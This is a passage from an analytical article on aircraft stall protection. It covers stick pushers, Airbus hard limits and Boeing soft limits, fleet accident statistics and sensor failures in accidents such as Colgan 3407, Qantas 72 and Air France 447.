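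An earlier incident supports this. On 8 May 1970, shortly after another BEA Trident left Heathrow for Naples, one of its crew probably retracted the slats (that version's equivalent of droops) by mistake. The shaker and pusher operated twice. The captain decided that the warning was false, and the co-pilot was turning to pull the override lever when he noticed a gauge showing that the slats were up. He extended them and the flight continued. The co-pilot told the inquiry that a pilot who is repeatedly pushed towards the ground for no apparent reason will eventually assume that the system is wrong.

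BEA investigated the incident as a mechanical fault, found nothing wrong and closed the file. Nobody at BEA learned until the inquiry that the crew had nearly disabled the system. A senior BEA manager, Captain Lowden, had asked for changes to training or a better lock on the lever, but the airline's operations staff did nothing.

The inquiry recommended teaching pilots about this type of stall and about the difference between the shaker and the pusher. It also recommended a lock to prevent crews from retracting the droops at too low a speed. The lock would also override the pilot, but before the danger begins. Under the threshold formula, it is much easier to justify than a pusher because it would rarely block a correct action. A pilot has almost no good reason to retract the droops 60 knots too early.

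### Colgan Air flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Q400, stalled while approaching Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

The first warning, from the stick shaker, came early because the crew had correctly turned on the Q400's switch for icing conditions. This switch makes the shaker operate at a smaller angle of attack, and therefore at a higher speed. But the crew had not told the airline's computer service about the ice when they requested landing speeds, so they were using 118 knots instead of 138. The shaker was therefore set to start 13 knots above the speed they had chosen. Neither pilot noticed the aircraft lose 50 knots in 21 seconds as it slowed towards that point.

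The NTSB report and the FAA's *Colgan Air Flight 3407, N200WQ*, a case study for the aviation industry, together give this sequence:

| Seconds after the shaker starts | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The shaker starts at 131 knots, with an angle of attack of about 8 degrees; the autopilot disconnects |
| 0.4 | The control columns move back |
| 1–7 | Engine power increases, the nose rises to 18 degrees above the horizon and the wing stalls |
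| 7 | First push, at about 100 knots and an angle of attack of 18 degrees; the captain pulls against it |
| 13 | Second push; the captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force and temporarily disconnects the pusher |
| 23 | Third push, which lasts until impact; the captain is still pulling |
| 27 | Impact |

The shaker started at 131 knots, 20 knots above the aircraft's stall speed of 111 knots. The captain's pull loaded the wing to 1.4 g, which multiplied the stall speed by √1.4, or about 1.18. This raised the stall speed to 131 knots and eliminated the margin.

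The NTSB's simulations showed that the aircraft would still have stalled if the captain had added power and held the column still. But the right response was easy. In another stick shaker incident, at Burlington, Vermont, a Colgan captain pushed the column forward and applied full power. The speed rose at once and the shaker stopped.

The NTSB concluded that the captain's reaction to the shaker should have been automatic but was instead consistent with startle and confusion. Investigators inferred this because he made none of the standard calls, never silenced the autopilot alarm, and pulled back when his training required something else. They also considered whether he had mistaken the problem for a tailplane stall, for which a training video on icing had told pilots to pull back. The NTSB thought this unlikely because the usual symptoms were missing and he did not carry out the full procedure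 in the video.

The NTSB found that the captain did not recognise the pusher's action as a proper step in a recovery, and that fighting it made the situation worse. If the captain had not resisted, the pusher would have lowered the nose, and with the right control inputs the aircraft might have regained flying speed in time. The NTSB was right not to put this more strongly, because the aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the ground when the approach began, it was rolling violently, and the first officer had retracted the flaps without being asked, which raised the stall speed further.

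A simulator session during the investigation suggests another reason for the captain's failure to respond to the pusher. After the shaker started, a pilot deliberately pulled the nose up until the pusher operated. The other pilot and the observers did not notice the push, because they couldn't tell whether the pilot or the machine was moving the column. The push at Staines was unmistakable but had no obvious cause, whereas on the Q400 it may have been hard to distinguish from the column's other movements.

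### How pilots now train for a push

Colgan did not include the pusher in its simulator syllabus. One of its examiners demonstrated it to pilots anyway, and most of them tried to recover by overriding it. Most of the Colgan pilots the NTSB interviewed had received no demonstration or instruction, and investigators could not establish whether the captain had ever seen a demonstration.

The stall exercises that the company did teach were the older kind, which rewarded pilots for holding altitude, and some examiners failed anyone who strayed by more than 100 feet. A pusher gives up altitude by design, so a pilot with this training could easily mistake a correct push for a fault.

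After the crash, the NTSB made recommendations to the FAA on stall training. Colgan began demonstrating the pusher in the simulator and added stalls that developed during realistic simulated flights, including some that began with the autopilot disconnecting. Its instructors also showed pilots how to overpower the pusher. Pilots need that skill in case the device fails, but the captain of flight 3407 had overpowered the pusher while it was working.

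Congress then required the FAA to ensure that airline pilots practise recovering from full stalls in realistic simulators. The FAA says the present standards require pilots to show that they reduce the angle of attack before adding power. For aircraft with stick pushers, the FAA's training circular also includes practice in letting the pusher act.

The simulators had to improve as well. Bombardier told investigators that the data it had supplied for Colgan's simulator did not cover how the Q400 behaved when the pusher operated after a stall. Pilots who practise beyond the limits of such data may learn how the simulator behaves rather than how the aircraft does. Even with better training, pilots may not respond correctly when a push surprises them, and experimenters have studied this in simulators.

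### Why ice can defeat a pusher

A pusher can fail to prevent a stall even when its sensors are working, because rough ice on the front of a wing disturbs the airflow and makes it separate from the upper surface at a smaller angle of attack. The FAA warns that on some wings, ice no rougher than medium sandpaper is enough to raise the stall speed.

The sensors measure the angle at which air meets the wing, but not the wing's condition. Suppose a clean wing stalls at 15 degrees and its pusher operates at 14. If ice lowers the stalling angle to 11 degrees, the wing can stall three degrees before the pusher operates, even though no component is faulty.

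The Q400's icing switch partly addresses the problem by making the shaker start earlier, but it does not change the pusher's threshold. Crews therefore have to fly faster in ice and respond to the shaker. Ice did not cause the Colgan crash, however. Investigators found that it only slightly affected the aircraft's performance.

### The price of letting pilots win

Any judgement about stick pushers has to allow for missing evidence. Accident files record the pushes that failed to save an aircraft, but there seems to be no industry-wide count of those that succeeded. Even the incident on the flight to Naples went into the official records as a possible mechanical fault.

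BEA's figures are a rare exception. If the doubtful case counts as genuine, five of the eight pushes in flight were correct, so p in the threshold formula is 5/8, or about 63 per cent. The pusher was then worth having unless a false push did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as leaving a mistaken pilot alone. Pilots who can stop a false push keep its harm well below that level. Eight events are too few for a precise estimate, and there may have been other pushes that BEA never heard about.

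Without an override lever, the crew at Staines could not have stopped a correct push, and Hawker Siddeley calculated that the aircraft would probably have recovered. But three other crews would have been unable to prevent a false push. With the sensors of the time, removing the lever would not have been worth the risk of false pushes.

How a pilot overrides the pusher also matters. At Staines, one pull of a lever disabled the protection, and the aircraft stalled within seconds. On the Q400, the captain had to keep pulling, and the pusher operated again after he had overcome it. The Q400's design is better for a pilot who reacts badly and then reconsiders, but the captain of flight 3407 had only 20 seconds between the pusher's first activation and the crash.

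## Envelope protection on airliners

A stick pusher physically moves the control column, so a pilot can overpower it by pulling harder the other way. Designers of fly-by-wire aircraft can avoid this by programming the flight control computers to carry out only part of a pilot's command. The Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire, entered service in 1988 with hard limits. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, was delivered in 1995 with soft limits.

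### What an Airbus pilot commands with the stick

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a small joystick beside the seat. As Niedermeier and Lambregts explain in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* (2012), the stick does not directly set the position of the elevators in normal flight. It commands a mixture of two quantities, known as C* ("C star"):

C* = Δn + (V₀/g)q

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the rate at which the nose is rising, g is the acceleration due to gravity and V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. Airbus uses a variant in which the weight given to q changes with airspeed. When the pilot centres the stick, the computers keep the aircraft on roughly its current path. They also trim the tailplane, so the pilot doesn't have to.

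This makes the aircraft easy to fly but removes a natural warning of low speed. If a conventional aircraft slows below the speed it is trimmed for, its nose drops, and the pilot has to keep pulling to stay slow. An Airbus under C* control raises its nose to hold its path as the speed falls, while the stick stays centred and the pilot feels no change in force. American certification rules require a steady pull to hold a speed below the trimmed one, and C* does not meet them. Airbus therefore had to provide equivalent safety in another way, and did so with protections at the edges of the flight envelope. One of these, the hard limit on angle of attack, partly makes up for the hazard created by the normal control system.

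As the angle of attack approaches the limit, the stick stops commanding C* and commands the angle of attack itself:

α = α₁ + s(α₂ − α₁)

Here α₁ is the angle at which the protection starts, α₂ is the maximum angle it allows, and s runs from 0 with the stick centred to 1 with the stick fully back. As an invented example, suppose the protection starts at 12 degrees and allows up to 16, and the wing reaches its maximum lift at 17. Pulling the stick halfway back then commands 14 degrees, and pulling it all the way back commands 16. If the engines are idling, the aircraft may sink, but the computers will lower the nose to keep the angle at 16 degrees.

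On the A330, the pilot also cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, pitch the nose more than 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down, or load the aircraft beyond 2.5 g with the flaps up.

The change in what the stick commands can cause trouble. In 2000 an Airbus A340 was cruising at 36,000 feet over the North Atlantic when turbulence triggered the angle-of-attack protection and a related function that applies high engine thrust. The pilots did not touch the stick for 18 seconds. With the protection active, a centred stick commanded the angle of attack at which the protection had started, and at cruising speed that angle produced far more lift than the aircraft needed. The aircraft climbed at up to 6,000 feet per minute, reached 38,400 feet, and came dangerously close to an A330 flying at 37,000 feet.

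A slight push on the stick would have restored normal control, but the crew did not know this was necessary because no sound or message told them that the protection had engaged. A stick pusher at least alerts the pilot by moving the column. The activation was false, since the pilots had not commanded anything dangerous, and Niedermeier and Lambregts report no sensor fault.

### Boeing's heavier column

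Boeing kept the conventional control column and most of its feel. Its control system on the 777 and 787, C*U, adds a term to C* that depends on the difference between the airspeed and a reference speed, which the pilot sets with the trim switches. If the aircraft slows, it gradually returns to the reference speed, as a conventional aircraft would.

The 777's stall protection makes the pilot work progressively harder to fly slowly. The pilot cannot set the reference speed below a minimum manoeuvring speed, so flying any slower requires a continuous pull on the column. Close to the stall, each further movement of the column takes more force, and the automatic tailplane trim stops. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft.

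In the simulator studies they reviewed, Niedermeier and Lambregts found neither control system clearly better. In one study, pilots flying without Boeing's kind of speed feedback may have had less work following the flight path, but controlled airspeed less well. In another, pilots came to prefer flying without the feedback, although some liked having to trim because it kept them involved.

Practical constraints, and not only design philosophy, may have shaped the choice between hard and soft limits. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, suggesting that rising forces work poorly on controls that move only a short distance. Once Airbus had chosen a sidestick, it may have had no practical way to build a soft limit.

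### Rogers's case for an override

Rogers, who chaired the pilots' union's aircraft evaluation committee, accepted that envelope protection had large benefits. Like Billings, he doubted that designers could foresee every emergency, so he objected to protection that pilots could not remove.

He gave examples of their failures. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and skimmed along the water. Its computers registered a landing only when there was weight on both main wheels, so they blocked reverse thrust and the other means of slowing down, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Airbus later changed the logic. The F-16 fighter also had hard limits, but its designers had not predicted a deep stall that pilots later encountered. The flight control system did not allow enough control movement to recover, and the pilots' last option was to eject. The manufacturer later added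 a manual override.

Rogers also argued that limits can prevent pilots from using performance they need. How much performance is lost depends on the speed. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft flying at less than about 1.6 times its normal stall speed will stall before it reaches 2.5 g. At those speeds the angle-of-attack limit applies first, and a pilot who could exceed it would gain only the small amount of lift left before the stall.

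At higher speeds the load limit applies first, and exceeding it can make a large difference. If an aircraft pulls out of a dive at constant speed V and constant load n, the height it loses is approximately:

h = (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where γ is the angle of the dive. At 300 knots in a 60-degree dive, a pull-out at 2.5 g takes about 2,300 feet. At 3.8 g, roughly the load that the structure must withstand before failing, it takes about 1,300. A pilot 1,800 feet above the ground would survive only by exceeding the limit.

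Rogers calculated that an A320 might withstand even more when light. A load of 2.5 g at its take-off weight of 169,750 pounds, plus a 50 per cent safety margin, is about 636,600 pounds. Dividing that by a weight of 130,000 pounds near the end of a flight gives 4.9 g. But he also reported a senior Airbus engineer's view that no engineering analysis supported the higher figure. Some parts of an aircraft do not become lighter as it burns fuel, so this division may overstate the g-load they can bear.

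### The China Airlines 747

Rogers's real example of a pilot exceeding 2.5 g was a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell out of control over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. The accident database Aviation Safety Network lists peak loads of 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet, about twice the usual design limit. The crew regained control. The aircraft suffered major structural damage, but only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

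The case shows that a large airliner can survive loads far beyond its limit. It is weaker evidence that the pilots needed those loads to survive, because the higher peak occurred more than 19,000 feet above the sea, where a gentler recovery may also have been possible.

The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor his instruments while preoccupied with an engine problem, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Functioning limits on bank and pitch might therefore have prevented the dive. A fair assessment of hard limits has to consider the emergencies they would prevent as well as those in which a pilot might want to exceed them.

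### Flying both designs at an imaginary mountain

Rogers's committee tested the two designs by flying escapes from imaginary terrain. Four pilots flew a Boeing 777-300, and three of them later flew an Airbus A330-200. The pilots began each escape in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute and pulled up at a set height. They pulled up either gently, at about three degrees per second, or as hard as the aircraft's recommended technique allowed.

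On the A330, this meant pulling the stick fully back and letting the computers find the limit. In the landing configuration, the aircraft spent 5.3 seconds below the height at which the pull began, compared with 7.8 seconds for the gentle pull. In the time the gentle pull took to bring the aircraft back to that height, the full pull brought it 115 feet above it.

Pulling up aggressively worked less reliably in the 777. In the landing configuration, the aircraft lost 67 feet in a fast pull and 50 in a slower one, although it gained more height later in the fast pull. In that pull, the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing at 105 knots with the engines at full thrust. A pilot trying to clear a real mountain could easily make the same mistake.

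The committee found no distinct performance advantage for soft limits. Pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently on the A330. The comparison was not perfectly fair, because all the A330 pilots had considerable experience on the A320, which handles similarly, and none was qualified on the 777. The test flights were also short, and the pilots knew exactly when to pull.

The 757 accident near Cali, described earlier, shows how consistency might help. According to the Colombian report, which Rogers quotes, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had held it exactly at the angle that triggers the shaker. Few pilots could do that by hand under such pressure. On an Airbus, the pilot pulls the stick fully back, and the speed brakes retract automatically.

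Despite these results, the committee preferred soft limits. It called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of a situation the designers had not foreseen. Before the tests, no American operator of fly-by-wire Airbuses was following the manufacturer's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Pilots who do not trust a hard limit may therefore not use the performance it offers. United Airlines changed its procedure because of the tests.

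Rogers proposed hard limits with a button to remove them as a compromise. A pilot could pull fully back first and press the button only if that was not enough. But the button resembles the Trident's override lever, which a confused crew used to disable a protection that was working. A startled pilot would at least have to take a separate action to remove the limits, whereas a 777 pilot can override the protection by continuing to pull.

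A button that released only the load limit would be safer still, because the angle-of-attack limit would continue to prevent a stall. The button would still provide most of the extra performance in a high-speed dive.

### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese near New York. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB published its accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, in 2010.

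Just before touchdown, a pilot flares the aircraft, raising its nose to slow the descent. The captain had no engine power and little speed, so he had only one chance to flare. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case study of the accident, gives the touchdown speed as about 125 knots and states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the NTSB's explanation. An Airbus simulation indicated that the computers had reduced the effect of the captain's pull on the stick during the last 50 feet. Even with the stick fully back, the aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the 17.5-degree maximum for its weight and configuration.

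The protection includes features that can weaken the pilot's commands, so it is more complicated than the rule that full back stick gives the maximum angle of attack. Airbus's training material did not explain how these features might affect the aircraft's response. The NTSB found that pilots would understand that response better if their training covered these effects, and recommended requiring Airbus operators to teach them.

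The same protection also helped, because the captain could pull the stick fully back without any risk of stalling, and a stall at 50 feet would have dropped the aircraft onto the water. On a 777 he could have used the remaining angle, but he would have had to judge for himself how close he was to a stall in the last few seconds of a glide. The accident is a good reason to tell pilots how a limit behaves close to the ground, but it gives little reason to remove the limit, because the unused 3.5 degrees lay within it.

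### Twenty-seven stalls, none on a fly-by-wire aircraft

As with stick pushers, accident files seldom record the stalls that envelope protection prevents, but accident rates across whole fleets can give some idea of its effect.

Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a review, co-written by Lambregts, that found 27 stall accidents between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths. Newman (2013), another of its authors, gives the period as 1993 to 2007 in *Recovery Program*. None of the accidents involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed soon after this period, but in both cases sensor faults had stopped the protection from working properly.

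If fly-by-wire made no difference, each stall would have had the same chance of involving a fly-by-wire aircraft as any other flight. With a fly-by-wire share of flights x, the chance that none of the 27 did so is (1 − x)²⁷:

| Fly-by-wire share of flights | Chance of no fly-by-wire aircraft among 27 stalls |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 15% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.2% |

The result depends heavily on fly-by-wire aircraft's share of flights. A traffic chart in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, published in February 2026, appears to put that share at about 6 per cent of jet flights in 1995 and 22 per cent in 2005. A straight line through those points, weighted by the growth in traffic, gives an average of about 15 per cent for 1993 to 2007, which would make luck an unlikely explanation.

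But Airbus counts only jets, while the review also covered commuter aircraft, many of them turboprops. If turboprops made a third of all flights, an invented figure, the fly-by-wire share would fall to 10 per cent and the chance of zero fly-by-wire stalls would rise to 6 per cent. Leaving out the commuter accidents instead would weaken the result more. If only 12 of the 27 stalls involved jets, also an invented figure, the chance of zero at a 15 per cent share would be 14 per cent.

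The calculation also treats the stalls as independent, but some probably had a common cause. In a later review of accidents and incidents from 1981 to 2010, Newman found 12 stalls while the autopilot was flying, five of them in a single type of aircraft. Ice played a part in 12 of the 64 stalls in that review. Of 22 upsets caused by ice in flight, 17 involved aircraft that remove ice with inflatable rubber boots, and only one involved an aircraft with heated wings. Some of the difference between fleets may therefore come from how they deal with ice.

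Only one of Newman's 64 stalls involved a fly-by-wire aircraft, and a sensor failure had disabled its protection. If fly-by-wire made no difference and these aircraft made 10 per cent of flights, the chance of finding one or none among the 64 stalls would be about 1 per cent. That chance rises to about 16 per cent if their share was 5 per cent. The true share is uncertain because fly-by-wire airliners did not exist for the first seven years of the period. The two reviews also overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

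Newman concludes that the data clearly show envelope protection to be effective against stalls. The data make this probable, but alone they are not enough to separate the effect of the protection from that of the other advantages of the aircraft that have it.

### Airbus's 91 per cent

Airbus has much more recent data. It divides jet airliners into four generations, with fly-by-wire aircraft in the fourth, and reports a 91 per cent lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents in the fourth generation than in the third. Fourth-generation aircraft had completed more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025.

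The 91 per cent figure appears to come from comparing averages over the whole life of each generation. That favours the fourth, because the third generation's average includes flights from the 1980s, when training and regulation were different. Comparing the same years is fairer. Over the last decade, the third generation had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and the fourth had none.

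This gap is too large to be due to luck. By a rough estimate, the fourth generation made about 150 million flights in the decade. At the third generation's rate, it would have had nine such accidents, and the chance of having none would be e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000.

Other differences between the fleets are harder to rule out. Fourth-generation aircraft are newer on average, and the airlines that buy them may have more money for training and maintenance. Airbus sells most of these aircraft, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their technology works. Its report attributes a notable part of the industry's improvement to regulation, safety culture and training, but does not measure their contribution separately.

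Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway during take-off or landing, offer a rough way to separate the effect of envelope protection from that of other improvements. Envelope protection should do little to prevent them, yet their fatal accident rate is also 60 per cent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. If newer aircraft and better operators caused that whole reduction, and reduced loss of control equally, they would have cut the loss-of-control rate to 40 per cent of its third-generation level. The actual figure is 9 per cent, so something else would have removed 78 per cent of the remaining accidents.

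Envelope protection is the obvious candidate. But the estimate is crude, because some fourth-generation aircraft also have technology to prevent runway excursions, and better training may reduce one kind of accident more than the other.

### Where the failures go in the statistics

The loss-of-control figures can also omit harm that protection systems cause. Airbus excludes from this category any accident caused mainly by a system failure or malfunction, including one related to the system's design. If a faulty protection system flew an airliner into the ground, the crash could therefore count as a system failure rather than a loss of control.

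Airbus places the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, with the older 737s, so the two MAX crashes involving MCAS do not count against the fourth. Airbus does not say in its report whether it classes them as loss of control or as system failures. At about 14 million flights a year, the third generation's rate of 0.06 per million flights corresponds to eight or nine fatal loss-of-control accidents in the decade. If two of those were the MAX crashes, removing them would still leave six or seven, compared with none in the fourth generation.

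The rate for fatal accidents of all kinds avoids this problem because it includes accidents caused by system failures. Over the last decade it was 0.04 per million flights for fourth-generation aircraft and 0.14 for the third generation. The fourth generation's rate was therefore about 70 per cent lower, even counting any fatal accidents caused by faulty protections.

Airbus excludes test and acceptance flights, and accidents that investigators have not yet classified, such as the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787. That crash killed 260 people after a loss of engine thrust.

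None of these figures can settle the dispute between hard and soft limits. The fourth generation includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, and Embraer's E-Jets, some of which have a simpler form of fly-by-wire. Airbus aircraft made 79 per cent of the generation's flights in 2025, so the record mostly covers aircraft with hard limits, but Boeing's aircraft also had no fatal loss of control during the decade.

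There are also too few Boeing flights to test soft limits separately. Suppose the 777 and 787 made 15 million flights in the decade, an invented figure. At the third generation's rate, we would expect 0.9 fatal loss-of-control accidents and a 41 per cent chance of none, so a clean record would be unsurprising even if soft limits gave no protection.

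## Envelope protection with false or missing data

Envelope protection depends on data from sensors on the outside of the aircraft, and bad data can make it fail in three ways. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading can make the computers lower the nose in safe flight, while a falsely low one can stop them from acting as the wing stalls. If the computers detect that their data are unreliable, they may also switch the protection off. All three have happened on Airbus aircraft.

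### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. It had three air data units, which turn sensor readings into values such as airspeed and angle of attack. One began to send spikes, or brief false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots heard warnings of both a stall and excessive speed.

Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but it had no effect for about two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

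According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), two functions together caused the first dive. The angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees. A related function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed and large angles of attack, moved them by another 6.

The computers had a filter against false readings. The A330 has one angle-of-attack vane on the left of the fuselage (vane 1) and two close together on the right (vanes 2 and 3). Its computers used the average of vanes 1 and 2. Designers often use the middle value of three sensors so that one wild reading has no effect, but Airbus did not do this for angle of attack because both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways.

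If either of those two differed too much from the middle of all three values, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next readings from vanes 1 and 2 as valid. Airbus's simulation of the first dive shows what happened when a second spike arrived at that moment:

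| Time after first spike begins | Data from vane 1 | Data from vane 2 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| 0 seconds | False spike, lasting under a second | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored value) |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° (new average) |

An angle of 50.6 degrees is implausible for an airliner in cruise, but averaging it with a correct reading produced a more plausible value. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched from normal law, the mode with full protection, to a more basic mode called alternate law. That would have turned off the angle-of-attack protection and made the dive less severe.

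The A330 also had three primary flight control computers, but all of them used the same faulty method. After the first dive, the system's internal checks removed the first computer from control of the elevators, and a second computer took over and commanded the next dive. The system reverted to alternate law only after that second dive.

Airbus had added the 1.2-second rule to fix another problem, which occurred on a test flight in December 1991. Vanes 2 and 3 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected vane 1, which was right. Airbus's safety analysts considered the possibility of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause they identified was a simultaneous error in two air data units. They calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

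The spikes caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the limit that regulators set for a failure of this severity. Whether spikes caused a dive depended as much on their timing as on their size. The same air data unit had produced similar spikes on the same aircraft in 2006, with no reported effect on its flight path.

Other design features limited the harm. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection waits two seconds before acting. The computers would already have rejected the source of a spike that lasted that long, so the same fault could not have caused a dive just before landing. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude. Such limits reduce F, the threshold formula's term for the harm from a false activation.

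The crew could have prevented the dives only by switching off the faulty unit's air data, and they had no message or procedure instructing them to do so. Airbus issued such a procedure eight days later. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, its crew switched off the air data within 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a dive.

Airbus then removed the 1.2-second rule from the software and added a check that rejects a source whose readings oscillate. The ATSB (2011) describes the new method as unaffected by incorrect data from any one of the three units. This method would not help if two units were wrong in the same way.

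### Two frozen vanes on Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in the rain. About eight minutes later, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes stopped moving, according to Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). Airbus concluded that they had frozen. Both were stuck at about 4.5 degrees, a normal angle for that part of the climb.

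The angle at which the protection starts falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the A321 reached Mach 0.675 (67.5 per cent of the speed of sound), that angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot, who had noticed something odd about the displayed speeds, disconnected the autopilot. The protection immediately engaged and lowered the nose, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

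The formula given earlier for Airbus's protection, α = α₁ + s(α₂ − α₁), roughly explains why the nose-down movement was hard to stop. The computers lower the nose when the measured angle of attack is greater than the angle the stick commands. Normally the measured angle then falls and the movement ends. In this case the measured angle stayed at 4.5 degrees, so the pilot had to command at least that angle to stop the nose from dropping.

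At Mach 0.675, the protection allowed up to 5.8 degrees. The stick therefore had to be (4.5 − 4.2)/(5.8 − 4.2), or about a fifth, of the way back. But the aircraft gained speed as it descended, which lowered both limits and meant the stick had to be pulled further back. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. At Mach 0.79, he had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back to stay level. Airbus later warned airlines that in some cases even a full pull might not stop the nose from dropping.

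The third vane was working, but it disagreed with the other two, so the computers rejected it. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's engineers on the ground. The engineers first suggested switching off air data unit 3, which was connected to the working vane. This made no difference, and the crew switched the unit back on.

The engineers then realised that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen and suggested switching off unit 2. The crew did so 55 minutes after the descent began. The system changed to alternate law, the protection stopped, and the captain no longer had to pull. The pilots could have removed the hard limit earlier, but only by taking away more of the computers' data, which few pilots would think of doing.

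Airbus turned this remedy into an emergency procedure for switching off two of the three units. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure compulsory on 9 December 2014.

### The same fault at Perpignan

Frozen vanes had caused a fatal crash six years earlier. On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 was on a check flight from Perpignan, France, before a German airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, which reproduces the official findings. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the French investigation, reports that water left inside the sensors froze shortly after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, and vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving.

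Vanes stuck at a constant low reading would cause a false activation if the aircraft flew fast enough, as on the Lufthansa flight. The A320 at Perpignan slowed down instead. Its true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen vanes still showed the small angle from the cruise. They outvoted the third vane, so the protection never engaged.

To check that the protection worked, the crew slowed the aircraft at only about 3,000 feet and waited for the computers to lower the nose. Their list of checks included the speeds at which the protection should act, but they did not stop the test when the aircraft slowed below those speeds. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The third vane must have triggered it, because the other two were stuck at too small an angle to do so.

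The captain applied full power and pushed the stick forward, but the tailplane was set almost fully nose-up, and the extra thrust also pushed the nose up. The nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea about a minute after the warning, killing all seven people on board.

French investigators blamed an improvised demonstration of a protection that could not work, and criticised the decision to try it at low height. A hard limit that fails without warning can be more dangerous than no limit, because a pilot who trusts it may fly closer to a stall than one who has no protection.

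### How automatic trim works against a recovery

At Perpignan, the automatic trim set the tailplane nose-up while the computers were holding the flight path. Nobody had deliberately chosen that setting, which can be dangerous near a stall.

Let e be the load needed to hold the path minus the measured load. A simplified version of the elevator command is:

δ = K₁e + K₂∫e dt

K₁ and K₂ are constants. The first term responds to the present error, and the second, the integral, adds up past errors. The integral is useful because even a small error makes it grow until the elevators correct the error. If K₂ were, hypothetically, 5 degrees per g per second, an error of 0.1 g lasting ten seconds would add 5 degrees of elevator.

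This works until the wing stalls. Raising the nose then no longer adds lift, so the error remains, the integral keeps growing, and the computers can hold the elevators fully nose-up. The automatic trim makes this worse by moving the whole tailplane in the same direction to relieve the elevators of a steady load.

A pilot who pushes forward must first overcome this accumulated nose-up command. The elevators respond within about a second, but the much larger tailplane moves slowly, so a short push may achieve little. The pilot also cannot feel through the sidestick how far the trim has moved.

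BFU explains that in normal law, the computers stop the trim from moving any further nose-up when the angle-of-attack protection engages. At Perpignan the protection never engaged, so the trim kept moving as the aircraft slowed. During the attempted recovery, the system reverted to direct law, its most basic mode, in which the trim no longer moves automatically. The pilots had to turn a wheel beside the throttles to lower the tailplane setting, and neither did.

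### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered cloud containing ice crystals. The ice blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The computers rejected the inconsistent speeds, disconnected the autopilot and changed to alternate law, which switched off the angle-of-attack protection.

The angle-of-attack vanes were still working, but the stall protection also needs a reliable airspeed because the angles at which it activates depend on the Mach number. The system therefore turned the protection off even though it still had the most important measurement, the angle of attack.

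The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. With the protection off, the computers carried out his command. The stall warning sounded, but he kept pulling and the aircraft stalled. In about a minute, the automatic trim moved the tailplane from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

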